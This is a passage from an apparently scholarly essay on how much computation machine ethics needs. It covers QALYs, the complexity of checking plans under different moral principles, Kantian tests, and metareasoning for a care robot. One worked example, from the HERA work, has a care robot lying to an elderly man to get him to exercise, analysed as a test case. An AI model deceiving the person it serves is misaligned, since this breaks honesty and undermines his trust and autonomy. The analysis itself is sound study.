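Accepting an approximate answer makes the robot's task easier only up to a point. The robot can guarantee at least half of the best possible total by giving all thirty extras to one resident, who will then be satisfied. To guarantee more than half, it would have to find a split that satisfies both residents whenever one exists.

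Real residents seldom have preferences this complicated. As with combinations of the robot's own actions, far fewer answers are enough if the values of the extras add up, or if the extras fall into groups that don't affect each other.

People may also give false answers. If the daughter knows that the robot adds up everyone's scores, she can avoid a visit by claiming that it would lower her score by 10 units when it would really lower it by 2. Economists have designed payment systems in which people do best by telling the truth, but these systems measure strength of preference by what people will pay. A rich daughter may offer £100 to avoid a minor inconvenience, while her poorer mother can't afford £20 for something she badly wants.

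### Two years at 0.7 or three at 0.4

Hospitals and governments have to compare benefits to different people anyway, and they do it by answering a much narrower question than act utilitarianism requires. They compare a few options, count one or two kinds of effect, and use standard values instead of asking everyone involved. Engineers can narrow the question similarly for machines. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* mentions using damage costs, with crash models supplying the intensity, duration and probability that Jeremy's users had to estimate.

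Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To value a condition in between, researchers may ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If the typical answer is seven, a year with the condition counts as 0.7.

The EQ-5D, a common health questionnaire, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. With five levels for each, it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states of health. Researchers ask people to value a small selection of these states and estimate the rest statistically. A doctor can then look up the value of a patient's state in a table instead of asking her to value thousands of states.

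Suppose a patient can have one of two treatments. The first would give her two years at 0.7, and the second would give her three years at 0.4.

- First treatment: 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 QALYs
- Second treatment: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 QALYs

The first treatment is better by 0.2 QALYs. If each year from the second treatment were worth 0.5, that treatment would provide 1.5 QALYs and be the better choice.

A health service also has to consider what else it could do with the money. It can put a monetary value on the QALYs a treatment provides and subtract the treatment's cost to get the net benefit. Someone has to decide what a year of healthy life is worth, but the calculation then takes a few seconds. Suppose the first treatment costs £7,000 and the second £3,000. At £30,000 per QALY, their net benefits are £35,000 and £33,000, so the first is still better. At £15,000 per QALY, they are £14,000 and £15,000,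 so the second is better.

QALYs deal with Robbins's doubt by convention. A year in full health counts as 1 for everybody, however much they enjoy it. This prevents a health service from favouring cheerful people, but it can disadvantage disabled people. If a permanent disability gives someone's years a value of 0.7, ten more years count as 7 QALYs for them and 10 for a person in full health, although both may want to live just as much.

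The comparison of 1.4 with 1.2 also leaves out much about the patient. She may want the third year because her first great-grandchild is due in it. The 0.4 reflects other people's view of her condition, and she may have got used to living with it. Her daughter might have to give up work to look after her for the extra year, or might be grateful to have that year with her. Two good years followed by death also count the same as any other pattern that adds up to 1.4.

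QALYs are even less suited to the robot's decision about the tablet. Suppose one missed tablet raises the patient's risk of a stroke by 1 in 100,000, and she would lose 5 QALYs if she had one. The expected loss is 0.00005 QALYs, or about 26 minutes of healthy life. The robot could weigh this against the annoyance of another reminder, but the questionnaire doesn't cover annoyance. A robot that counted only QALYs would therefore treat even the tenth reminder as harmless, unless the reminders made her anxious or depressed.

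## What it costs to follow duties and rules

A robot that follows duties doesn't have to work out how many minutes of healthy life the patient would lose by missing a tablet. If one of its rules forbids lying, it can reject telling her that her heart tablet is a sweet without predicting the consequences or adding them up. Many people therefore expect rules to need less computation than utilitarianism. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, recommends rule-based theories for machines partly because "rules are computationally tractable".

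A rule that names forbidden acts takes very little work to check, but a rule that mentions harm can take as much work as maximising wellbeing.

### The trolley as a planning problem

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) compares several moral principles by how hard it is to judge a finished plan under each. It starts from an ordinary planning problem and adds events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. Every fact and action gets a number, positive for good and negative for bad. An action's number doesn't have to match its effects, so a designer can count lying as bad even when its effects are all good.

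One of their examples is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Pulling the lever is the bystander's only action, and the trolley moves by itself at times 1 and 2. The one man counts for +1 if he lives and −1 if he dies, and the five together count for +5 or −5. Everything else, including pulling the lever, counts for 0. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander pulls the lever and 1 − 5 = −4 otherwise.

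In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track. The final states are again worth 4 and −4, but Lindner and colleagues give pushing him a value of −1.

They define each principle by the plans it permits:

- The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative value.
- The utilitarian principle permits a plan if the agent could not have reached any state with a higher total.
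- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if leaving out some of its steps would not have avoided any of the harms in the final state.
- The Asimovian principle, based on Asimov's first law of robotics, permits a plan if no other plan would have avoided any of those harms.
- The principle of double effect permits a plan if no action in it is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a total above zero.

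The table applies these definitions to both cases. Its last column shows how hard it is to check a plan in general, which the next part explains.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing | Difficulty of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Linear time |
| Utilitarian | Permits | Permits | Forbids | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | co-NP-complete |
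| Asimovian | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | PSPACE-complete |
| Double effect | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | co-NP-complete |

The Asimovian principle forbids both options here, because each leaves somebody dead whom the other would have saved. The ranking of Asimov's three laws doesn't help the bystander choose, since both deaths fall under the first law.

### What the robot has to compare the plan with

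To apply the deontological principle, a program looks up the value of each action in the plan and stops if it finds a negative one. A plan with a thousand steps takes at most a thousand lookups. The program doesn't have to evaluate what the agent could have done instead.

To check a plan against the do-no-harm principle, the program has to consider versions of the plan with different combinations of steps left out. Leaving out one step at a time isn't enough. Suppose the care robot gives its patient three painkillers in an evening, and any two of them are an overdose. The robot would have had to leave out two to prevent the overdose. Leaving out every step isn't enough either. Suppose the patient starts the evening in pain, and the robot gives her a painkiller that works but then lifts her clumsily, so the pain returns. She would still be in pain if the robot had done nothing, but not if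 it had left out only the lift.

If the robot can leave out any combination of steps, each extra step doubles the number of versions of the plan to check. Lindner and colleagues show that the problem is hard in general by building a logic puzzle into a plan. Each early step makes one variable true, and leaving that step out makes the variable false. The robot can avoid the harm at the end only if some combination of omissions solves the puzzle.

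Problems in co-NP are yes-or-no problems for which a "no" is quick to check. Anyone can show that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle by naming the harm and the steps to leave out, but there may be no short way to show that a plan doesn't break it. Nobody knows a fast general method for co-NP-complete problems.

Applying the doctrine of double effect requires a similar search to find out whether a harm was a means to the goal. The program deletes effects instead of steps and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a lamp and a candle both light a room and make an object visible. Deleting the light from either one alone makes no difference, so the program has to delete both to find that the light was a means. Deleting every instance can also mislead. If somebody presses a toggle switch twice, removing one press changes whether the lamp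 ends up on, but removing both does not.

The utilitarian check has to rule out every better state the agent could have reached by any plan, which is as hard as planning itself. To show this, we can add two bells to any planning problem, each worth 1 once it has rung. The robot can ring the first bell at any time, but it can ring the second only after reaching the original problem's goal. Nothing else has any value. The plan "ring the first bell" scores 1, and a utilitarian permits it only if the robot could never have reached the goal and scored 2. A program that could quickly judge this one-step plan could therefore quickly determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

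The Asimovian check is just as hard, although it doesn't add anything up. Doing nothing while someone comes to harm is permissible only if no plan would have prevented the harm, and finding out whether such a plan exists is again a planning problem. Much of the utilitarian's difficulty therefore comes from having to consider everything the agent could have done, which a duty to prevent harm also requires.

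These are worst-case results, and individual cases can be easier. The trolley case, for example, has only two possible final states. The do-no-harm check is also manageable for short plans, because the number of versions depends on the length of the plan. A ten-step plan has 1,024 versions whether the robot keeps track of thirty facts about the home or three thousand.

The results also cover only checking an existing plan. To find a plan without forbidden acts, the robot can exclude those acts and plan with the rest, but this is an ordinary planning problem and so PSPACE-complete in general. A robot can avoid the search by doing nothing if its only duty is not to lie, but not if it has promised to get its patient to an appointment.

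### Why Reynolds found no difference

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action has to satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long it takes to meet each condition. Hedonism was the least complex, while consequentialism and deontology belonged to equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that consequentialism and deontology both required exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the linear-time result for deontology in the longer article that Lindner and colleagues published in 2020.

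Both results can be correct, because they probably assume the machine starts with different information. In Lindner and colleagues' analysis, the program receives a finished plan and a value for every action in it, so someone else has already decided which acts are wrong. A machine that must find and evaluate the possible courses of action itself does mostly the same work under either theory.

Suppose a robot examines all 1,048,576 sequences of ten steps, with four possible actions at each step. Testing each sequence against ten duties takes about 10.5 million tests, and adding up the wellbeing of ten people for each sequence takes about 10.5 million additions. An eleventh step would multiply both figures by four. Replacing the sum with a list of duties saves very little computation here, because most of the robot's work is producing the sequences.

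### Deciding that something is a lie

Someone has to enter the −1 for a forbidden act, and where they enter it can change the verdict. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who won't exercise. The robot lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, and he starts exercising and becomes healthy.

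They value his good health at +5, his bad health at −5 and his false belief at −1. Lying therefore gives a total of 4 and not lying gives −5, so utilitarianism permits the lie. Double effect forbids it, because the false belief is the means by which the robot gets him to exercise. They add that a designer could put the −1 on the act of lying instead of the belief. The deontological principle from the 2019 paper forbids the lie if the act has the −1, but permits it if the belief does, because the act then counts for 0.

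A designer can't enter a value for every sentence a robot might say. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ strings of ten words, and even the small fraction that make sense are too many to label. The robot instead needs a program that decides whether saying a sentence in a given situation would be a lie. "Your doctor prescribed this" may be true and still deceive a patient whose doctor has since told her to stop taking the drug. The program needs the facts and has to predict how she will interpret the sentence. Stenseke includes semantics, the meaning of the words in a rule, among the things that can make rule-following intractable.

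Whether an act breaks a rule may also be uncertain. In the network of probabilities for the patient's evening, after she refused, there was a 29% chance that she had already had her tablet, so it is unclear whether handing her another would break the rule "never give a double dose". If the rule forbids any risk of a double dose, the robot can never give anyone a tablet. If it allows risks of up to 1%, the robot may give out 100 tablets at that risk, each permissible on its own, and have a 63% chance of giving at least one double dose. A deontologist needs some way to deal with such risks, and the robot then needs the same probabilities as a utilitarian robot.

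### When duties conflict

The care robot has a duty to respect its patient's refusal and a duty to prevent harm. Each is easy to state, but the robot can't always fulfil both.

A designer could rank the duties. If respecting refusals comes first, the robot lets the patient go without her heart drug even when that might kill her, which many doctors would accept for a competent adult. If preventing harm comes first, the robot may hide her vitamins in her jam to prevent a trivial harm. A ranking is easy to compute with, but it can't take into account how serious the harm is.

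The British philosopher W. D. Ross rejected any fixed ranking of duties. He held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, each of which gives a reason for or against an act. When these duties conflict, a person has to judge which matters more in that case. To do this, the robot would have to estimate how likely the patient is to be harmed and how badly, estimates that rules seemed to make unnecessary.

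The designer could instead decide every conflict in advance. Ten duties that can each be absent, weak or strong in a given situation produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Nobody could judge them all by hand, and two situations with the same combination might still call for different actions.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) criticise systems built on moral intuitions for having to deal with intuitions that conflict. They try to avoid this problem by deriving ethical principles from what makes reasons for action coherent. In their view, an action rests on reasons and so has the conditional form "if these reasons apply, do this", which suits machine instructions. They say this approach also gives a better account of when to respect autonomy. A robot using it would still have to find out whether the conditions hold, including whether the patient is competent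 to refuse.

Conflicts between duties can take a lot of computation to settle, even when all the duties are equally strong. Suppose a robot in a care home has made sixty promises, and some pairs of them clash. If it should keep as many as possible, it has to find the largest group of promises with no clashes, which is an NP-hard problem called Independent Set. If promises clash only when their times overlap, the robot can use a fast method. It keeps the promise that finishes earliest, drops those that overlap with it, and repeats with the rest.

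The robot also has much less to do if its duty is only to keep every promise that doesn't clash with one it has already decided to keep. It can go through the list once, accepting or dropping each promise. It may keep far fewer promises than it could have, but a deontologist need not think it has done wrong, because few deontologists hold that people must maximise the number of promises they keep.

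### Kant's test as a procedure

Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher most closely associated with deontology, based his moral test on a basic principle, the categorical imperative, rather than on a list of forbidden acts. Under its first version, the Formula of the Universal Law, people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, writes it as "I will do [action] for [purpose]".

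Olson's example is Karli, who wants to travel and is thinking of borrowing money from her friend Jan with a false promise to repay it. She applies the test in three steps:

1. State the maxim: "I will make a false promise to get money to travel."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise.
3. Look for a contradiction between acting on the maxim and living in that world.

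Karli has to find out whether her maxim makes sense in that world, whereas under the Golden Rule she might ask whether she would like such a world. Philosophers disagree about what "makes sense" means here. On the logical reading, the practice of promising would no longer exist, so she couldn't make a promise. On the teleological reading, the maxim is contradictory if everyone acting on it would conflict with purposes that all rational beings have. On the practical reading, her promise would no longer get her the money, because Jan wouldn't believe it.

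The reading affects which acts fail the test. Murder doesn't depend on any social practice, so people could still commit it in a world full of murderers. The logical reading therefore needs an extra kind of contradiction to forbid it. The practical reading forbids murder for money more directly, since somebody else would murder the killer for the same money.

### From Powers's proposal to a formal logic

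*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* describes three ways a machine could apply the test. It could check only for consistency, deducing actions directly from facts. It could use commonsense reasoning, with defaults like those researchers developed for the frame problem. Or it could check for coherence, using a logic like the one used to revise a set of beliefs when a new belief doesn't fit.

In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers says a bare consistency check may be "vacuous", forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. For example, "Everyone who wants money makes a false promise" and "Karli gets money by making a false promise" don't logically contradict each other. They do so only when somebody adds that people stop believing promises that are usually false. Default reasoning makes it easier to give the machine such facts, but it is generally harder to compute than ordinary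 logic, even with simple true-or-false statements.

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that an ethical theory for machines must allow people to build machines that follow it, and that Kant's does not. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, but engineers would build the machine to serve their own purposes and program it to obey.

Tonkens's objection is strongest against a machine that is supposed to be a moral agent in Kant's full sense. Sanwoolu replies that the categorical imperative can guide and test the maxims of an AI system that isn't such an agent. A care robot could run the test as a safety check without being free, much as a calculator can add without understanding numbers. The objection concerns whether anyone should build the machine, so it doesn't affect how much computing the test needs.

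Olson wrote a formal version of the test using the practical reading. A program replaces the particular people in a maxim with variables, so that Karli's maxim becomes:

∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

Karli's maxim, when universalized, is that everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to someone. In Olson's logic, acting on a maxim implies that the action causes its purpose, and whatever an action causes happens whenever the agent does the action. If the machine also knows that false promises bring in no money when everyone who needs money makes them, then Karli's promise must both get her the money and not get it, so her maxim fails.

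Olson demonstrates the logic on three cases from Kantian ethics and reports that it can reach moral conclusions without built-in moral intuitions if it has enough non-moral background knowledge. The logic doesn't account for probability, because a false promise that works nine times out of ten doesn't always bring about its purpose.

Olson's system is also limited by its use of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every set of first-order statements, whether they contradict each other. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but otherwise it may never end, so a program may run forever on an acceptable maxim. In *Coleman's Kantian Computers*, Richard raises a stopping problem for an earlier proposal from 1996 and adds that it gave no detail about its central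 program, Prational. A designer can avoid endless searches by restricting the test to a finite list of people and objects, though the number of combinations to check may still be huge.

### Predicting a world that never existed

To apply the test in Karli's case, a machine must above all predict how people would respond if everyone acted on the maxim.

Sometimes this is easy because the imagined world is so extreme. Suppose a lender gains £10 when a borrower repays a £100 loan and loses £100 when the borrower doesn't. The lender loses money on average if more than about 9% of promises to repay are false. In the world of Karli's maxim, every such promise is false, so a machine can predict that lending would stop without knowing the exact threshold. It also doesn't have to predict how Karli's own promise would affect Jan.

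The care robot's case is harder. Its maxim might be "I will hide a refused tablet in food to keep the patient healthy." If every carer did this, patients might find out and stop eating anything they hadn't prepared themselves, and hiding tablets would no longer work. But many patients might never find out, and some might be too confused to realise that their food contained tablets. The maxim passes only if the second prediction is right. Nobody can collect data from a world in which all carers behave this way, and a machine that tried to simulate it would have to predict how large numbers of people respond to each other, which is difficult.

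### Which maxim to test

The result also depends on how the robot describes its action. Suppose its maxim is "I will hide a refused tablet in apricot jam on a Tuesday when the patient has a visitor from Leeds, to keep her healthy." If everyone acted on that, hardly anyone would hide a tablet, so patients would go on trusting their food and the trick would still work. A robot could get almost any act through the test by adding enough detail to the maxim.

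Olson leaves conditions such as "when the patient refuses" out of the formal maxims to prevent this kind of tailoring, while accepting that context matters in moral reasoning. As a result, the robot can't distinguish cases that really are different, such as hiding a tablet from a competent adult and from someone with severe dementia whose family and doctor have agreed to it. If each of twenty facts about a situation could be included in the maxim or left out, there would be 1,048,576 possible maxims. The robot needs a way to tell which facts are relevant, and the test doesn't provide one.

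Harmless maxims can fail too. Suppose the robot always rings the pharmacy at ten past nine to avoid the queue. If everyone who wanted to avoid the queue did the same, there would be a queue, so the maxim fails on the practical reading. Olson's method might rescue it, because the program replaces particular things in the action with variables. If the programmer enters the time as a separate item, the universal law has everyone ringing at *some* time, which needn't cause a queue. But if the programmer defines a single action called "ring at ten past nine", the time stays in and the maxim fails, even though the robot makes the same phone call.

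Another version of the categorical imperative tells people never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. In 2018, Felix Lindner and Martin Bentzen wrote a program for this version, which Lindner summarises in *Felix Lindner Publications*. The program represents the agent's goals and how each action affects the people involved. The stricter readings of the rule depend on whether an action directly affects someone, while a wider one requires maximising the number of people whom the agent treats as ends, which means comparing the available actions as a utilitarian does. Lindner and Bentzen say that the program can't handle one of Kant's cases satisfactorily. The tablet in the jam would also be difficult, because the patient wants both to stay healthy and to decide what she swallows, and the programmer has to choose which to enter as her end.

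## Acting well without the full calculation

Utilitarians have long replied to the complaint that nobody can do all this arithmetic by saying that act utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness. On this view, it states what makes an act right, and an agent may use a different decision procedure to choose its acts. For example, "Buy the ticket that will win" is a perfect criterion for choosing a lottery ticket, but a buyer can't use it as a procedure without knowing which ticket will win.

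John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this answer in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had said that people don't have time before acting to work out the effects on everyone's happiness. Mill replied that humanity had already had its whole past to learn what effects different kinds of action tend to have. He compared moral rules with the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors take the almanac to sea with the calculations already done.

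Henry Sidgwick argued that happiness can be the standard for judging acts without being what people always aim at. If parents who simply love their children bring about more happiness than parents who love them for the sake of the general good, then simple love is better by that standard. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that objections based on the difficulty of applying the theory fail because they don't distinguish sharply enough between a criterion of right action and a procedure for making decisions.

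### Rules for everyday use

The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, someone with plenty of time and information works out which act has the best results. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have learned so thoroughly that they feel bad about breaking them. Hare thought people should mostly live by the rules and use critical thinking to choose them. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) classes this as indirect utilitarianism, because the procedure for deciding what to do differs from the criterion for what is right.

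Rule utilitarianism changes the criterion as well. Adams (1976) writes in *Motive Utilitarianism* that act utilitarians apply the test of utility to acts, while rule utilitarians apply it to things such as practices and types of action. Suppose the rule "never hide medicine in food" has the best results overall, but one evening hiding the patient's tablet in her jam would do 3 units more good than accepting her refusal. A rule utilitarian says that hiding it would be wrong. Hare would say that it would be right, but that a well-trained carer wouldn't do it, and that training carers to make exceptions would do more harm than good.

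*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* applies Hare's levels to a robot that reminds an elderly patient, Edith, to take her medicine. The essay starts from EthEl, a prototype by Michael and Susan Anderson that scores each action for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. When Edith is an hour late and in no danger, a reminder scores 0, 0 and −1, while leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2, so EthEl leaves her alone. Later, when the delay is dangerous, a reminder scores 2, 2 and −1, and its total of 3 is higher than the earlier total of 2 for leaving her alone.

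The essay proposes a successor, HedonMed, that would calculate welfare directly. If its clock showed it couldn't finish in time, it would fall back on rules of thumb such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes". It would keep calculating in the background and replace the rule's answer once it had a better one. Although the essay says the technology for HedonMed doesn't exist yet, the fallback is easy to build. A robot with two seconds to decide can calculate for one and a half, then use the rule if it has no answer.

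### Someone still has to choose the procedure

If the best procedure is the one with the best results, finding it requires someone to predict the results of every procedure. With twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible procedures, a number with more than 630,000 digits, so nobody can check them all. The effects of a rule in a million robots also spread through families and health services, and they don't cancel out the way the unknown effects of one phone call might.

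Comparing two particular procedures is much easier, and also easier than comparing two acts, because a hospital can test the procedures in a trial. If 1,000 patients get robots that follow one rule, another 1,000 patients get robots that follow a different rule, and wellbeing varies between patients with a standard deviation of 5 units, the trial will usually detect an average difference of about half a unit per evening. Mill's answer therefore makes the prediction easier.

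The trial measures only effects that occur while it runs. Kanwal and colleagues give a small example of what it can miss. A social network has five users: two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation but cause resentment that fades slowly. The table gives the total welfare of each policy, where values nearer zero are better.

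| Steps counted | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that looks two steps ahead chooses the harsher policy and loses about 0.32 units in the long run. Kanwal and colleagues call this loss regret. They could calculate it because they had written the equations for all five users. For a real social network, calculating the regret from a shortcut would require the same calculation that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

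In *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, Kuipers concludes that every workable method is a heuristic, since nobody can compute the ideal. This includes maximising expected utility, which a program can do only in a model far simpler than the world. He recommends that robots also use his other two kinds of heuristic, rules and comparisons with past cases, since each of the three can rule out options that another would allow. For example, counting lives saved might favour killing one patient to give organs to five others, but no good surgeon would do it.

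### When thinking longer pays

A robot that can either follow a rule or calculate needs to know when calculating is worth the time. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a rational agent should count the cost of its own thinking when it maximises expected utility. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a method for programs. The program treats each piece of computation as an action and compares its expected benefit with its cost:

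value of thinking = expected utility of the choice after thinking − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of the delay

It continues thinking while this is positive.

In the first table of expected utilities, waiting an hour was worth 3.1 and reminding the patient was worth 2.0, assuming a 0.7 chance that she would take the tablet after an hour. Now suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.6, and the robot could find out which by analysing its records of the past month.

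| Chance of success after an hour | Value of waiting | Value of reminding | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.0 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Remind |

If the robot decides now, it will wait, with an expected value of 3.1 units. If it analyses the records first, the expected value is the average of 4.4 and 2.0, which is 3.2. The analysis raises the expected value by 0.1 units. If each minute of delay reduces the value by 0.01 units, the robot should do the analysis when it takes less than ten minutes.

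If the chance is instead either 0.75 or 0.65, waiting is worth 3.75 or 2.45, which is better than reminding in both cases. The analysis would make the robot's figures more accurate, but it is worth nothing because it can't change what the robot does.

The same method can be used to value gathering facts. After the patient refused, there was a 29% chance that she had already taken her tablet, in which case giving her another would be worth −10. With this included, the robot's best option without checking is still to wait, but waiting is now worth only 0.17. If the robot counts the tablets in her bottle first, it can leave her alone when she has taken one and wait when she hasn't, which is worth about 2.2. Counting the tablets therefore adds about 2 units, twenty times as much as analysing the records.

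More thinking usually brings smaller and smaller gains. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this for a language model answering exam-style questions that included images and weren't about ethics. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for its reasoning, the model answered 67.7% correctly. This rose to 72.3% with 4,000 tokens, 75.2% with 8,000 and 76.0% with 16,000. The first doubling gained 4.6 percentage points and the last gained 0.8, although the last added four times as many tokens. Reasoning that is cut off too early can also be worse than none. With a limit of 1,024 tokens the model scored 61.6%, compared with 68.9% without reasoning.

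### Calculating whether to calculate

To find that analysing the records was worth 0.1 units, the robot had to work out its best choice for each possible result of the analysis. This took more arithmetic than choosing between waiting and reminding. The robot could also calculate whether that arithmetic was worth doing, then whether this new calculation was worth doing, and so on without end, using up more of the evening at each level.

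Russell and Wefald shorten this calculation with quick estimates. For example, a program can assume that it will act immediately after the next piece of thinking. This takes little computation, but it fails when two pieces of thinking are useful only together. If neither the pharmacist's advice nor the patient's records alone would change the robot's choice, its program will value each at zero and consult neither, even if the two together would show that the robot was about to make a mistake.

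Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the regress by judging programs instead of decisions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same surroundings. Suppose a designer runs three programs on a care robot's processor through 1,000 simulated evenings, with these invented results:

- The first always follows a rule and averages 2.6 units.
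- The second always calculates, but so slowly that the patient is often asleep before it finishes. It averages 2.2.
- The third follows the rule for vitamins and calculates for heart drugs, and averages 2.9.

The third is the best of these, and it never calculates whether to calculate. It only reads the label on the bottle.

Russell and Subramanian say that provably bounded optimal programs can be constructed, and they study a class of designs for which the best configuration can be found efficiently. For most robots, nobody knows how to find the best program, and a designer comparing candidates has to decide when to stop. Bounded optimality is a criterion that a program can meet without anyone having calculated that it does, so designers still need a procedure for finding a good program. Unlike the robot, they can spend months on one choice, which will then serve for millions of decisions.

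### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in the 1950s that people usually decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Suppose a robot has 1,000 options, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. To find the best, it has to evaluate all 1,000, and the best will be worth about 99.9 on average. If it instead accepts the first option worth at least 95, it will get 97.5 on average after evaluating about twenty options, and that number would be about the same if it had a million to choose from.

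This works because one option in twenty is good enough. If only one in a million were good enough, satisficing would take about as long as looking for the best. For the residents who quarrelled at dinner, finding out whether any seating plan would separate at least 100 quarrelling pairs is as hard, in the worst case, as finding the best plan.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes satisficing part of the criterion of right action. It says that an artificial agent's one duty is to satisfice expected welfare, and counts a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. By that definition, the robot couldn't call the daughter out of a meeting to save her mother from a stroke, because the daughter would be annoyed. The essay doesn't apply the definition consistently, since it also says a doctor should let one patient bear a small pain if another needs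 the medicine to survive. More generally, if the robot could do 10 units more good without making anyone worse off, it is hard to see why doing less would be right. Satisficing is easier to defend as a way of saving time than as part of the criterion.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that moral theories should pay more attention to time. In *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), he imagined a manual for moral emergencies, modelled on those that explain how to treat bleeding or burns before a doctor comes. Its users would need rules that end deliberation. "But that would be breaking a promise" can end deliberation if everyone accepts it as a sufficient reply, but a person who always asks for further justification loses the benefit of the rule.

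Dennett also doubted that people could check such rules against their consequences. He asked whether the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979 was a good or a bad thing. It frightened many people and cost a great deal of money. It also led to stricter safety rules, which may have prevented a worse accident. But it made nuclear power less popular, and the coal burned instead may have killed more people than the accident did. An engineer who had foreseen the accident exactly would still not have known whether to give it a positive or negative value, and years of hindsight had not settled the question. The manufacturer of a care robot could have the same difficulty learning from the robot's results.

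### Three programs and 300 decisions

Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much computing a robot could save by storing what it learns as rules. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions, and gave every action a random value between −40 and +40. The programs could learn these values only by acting. Each program made 300 decisions.

- The first program tried every action in a situation. After that, it compared all the stored values each time the situation came up and chose the action with the highest.
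- The second repeated any action that it knew to have a positive value, and tried a new one only if it knew of none.
- The third learned like the first, but then stored a rule of the form "in this situation, do this" and stopped comparing.

All three stabilized after about 100 decisions. The second was much faster than the first but reached only satisfactory values, because it would stop searching at an action worth +2 and miss one worth +38. The third reached the same values as the first with about a twentieth of the computation.

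That saving depends on the situations coming up again. With ten situations and 300 decisions, each comes up about thirty times. If twenty yes-or-no facts distinguished the situations and all combinations were equally likely, the chance of at least one situation coming up twice in 300 decisions would be only about 4%. The third program would then have hundreds of rules that it would probably never use. A designer could make it treat similar situations alike, but the program would need information about which similarities matter.

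The programs also had to try bad actions to learn that they were bad, which a care robot can't safely do with heart drugs. Stenseke and Balkenius say that trying everything is viable only when no action is devastating.

They describe the third program as a mixture of consequentialism and deontology, inspired by rule utilitarianism. Its rules are stored results. If lying had the highest value in some situation, the program would adopt the rule "lie" and keep it after circumstances changed.

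### Judgement as calculation done in advance

A robot can also learn a general skill instead of separate rules. Kanwal and colleagues interpret virtue ethics, which emphasises good character over rules or results, as this kind of skill. In their model, a virtuous agent has learned from experience which action suits which situation, so the calculation happens during training and the agent doesn't look ahead at all when it acts.

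Suppose that training takes a trillion steps and reduces each later decision from a million steps to 1,000. After about a million decisions, the training has saved as many steps as it took. One robot making ten decisions a day would need about 270 years to reach that number, but 10,000 such robots sharing the same training would need ten days. Mill's almanac saves work in the same way, because astronomers calculate the tables once and every ship uses them.

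Learned judgement is fast but, as Kanwal and colleagues point out, sensitive to context. A robot that has learned to deal with refusals from thousands of patients may respond well when a patient is tired or cross, but badly when one refuses because her tablets have changed colour, if nothing like that happened in training.

Language models do both kinds of calculation. Training gives them a ready response to "A patient refuses her heart tablet. What should I do?" They use roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers in one word does no more work on a hard question than on an easy one of the same length. Many models can now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 1,000 tokens first can use much more computation on this particular patient, and may consider a reason for her refusal that it would have missed by answering immediately.

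### Does longer reasoning change what models choose?

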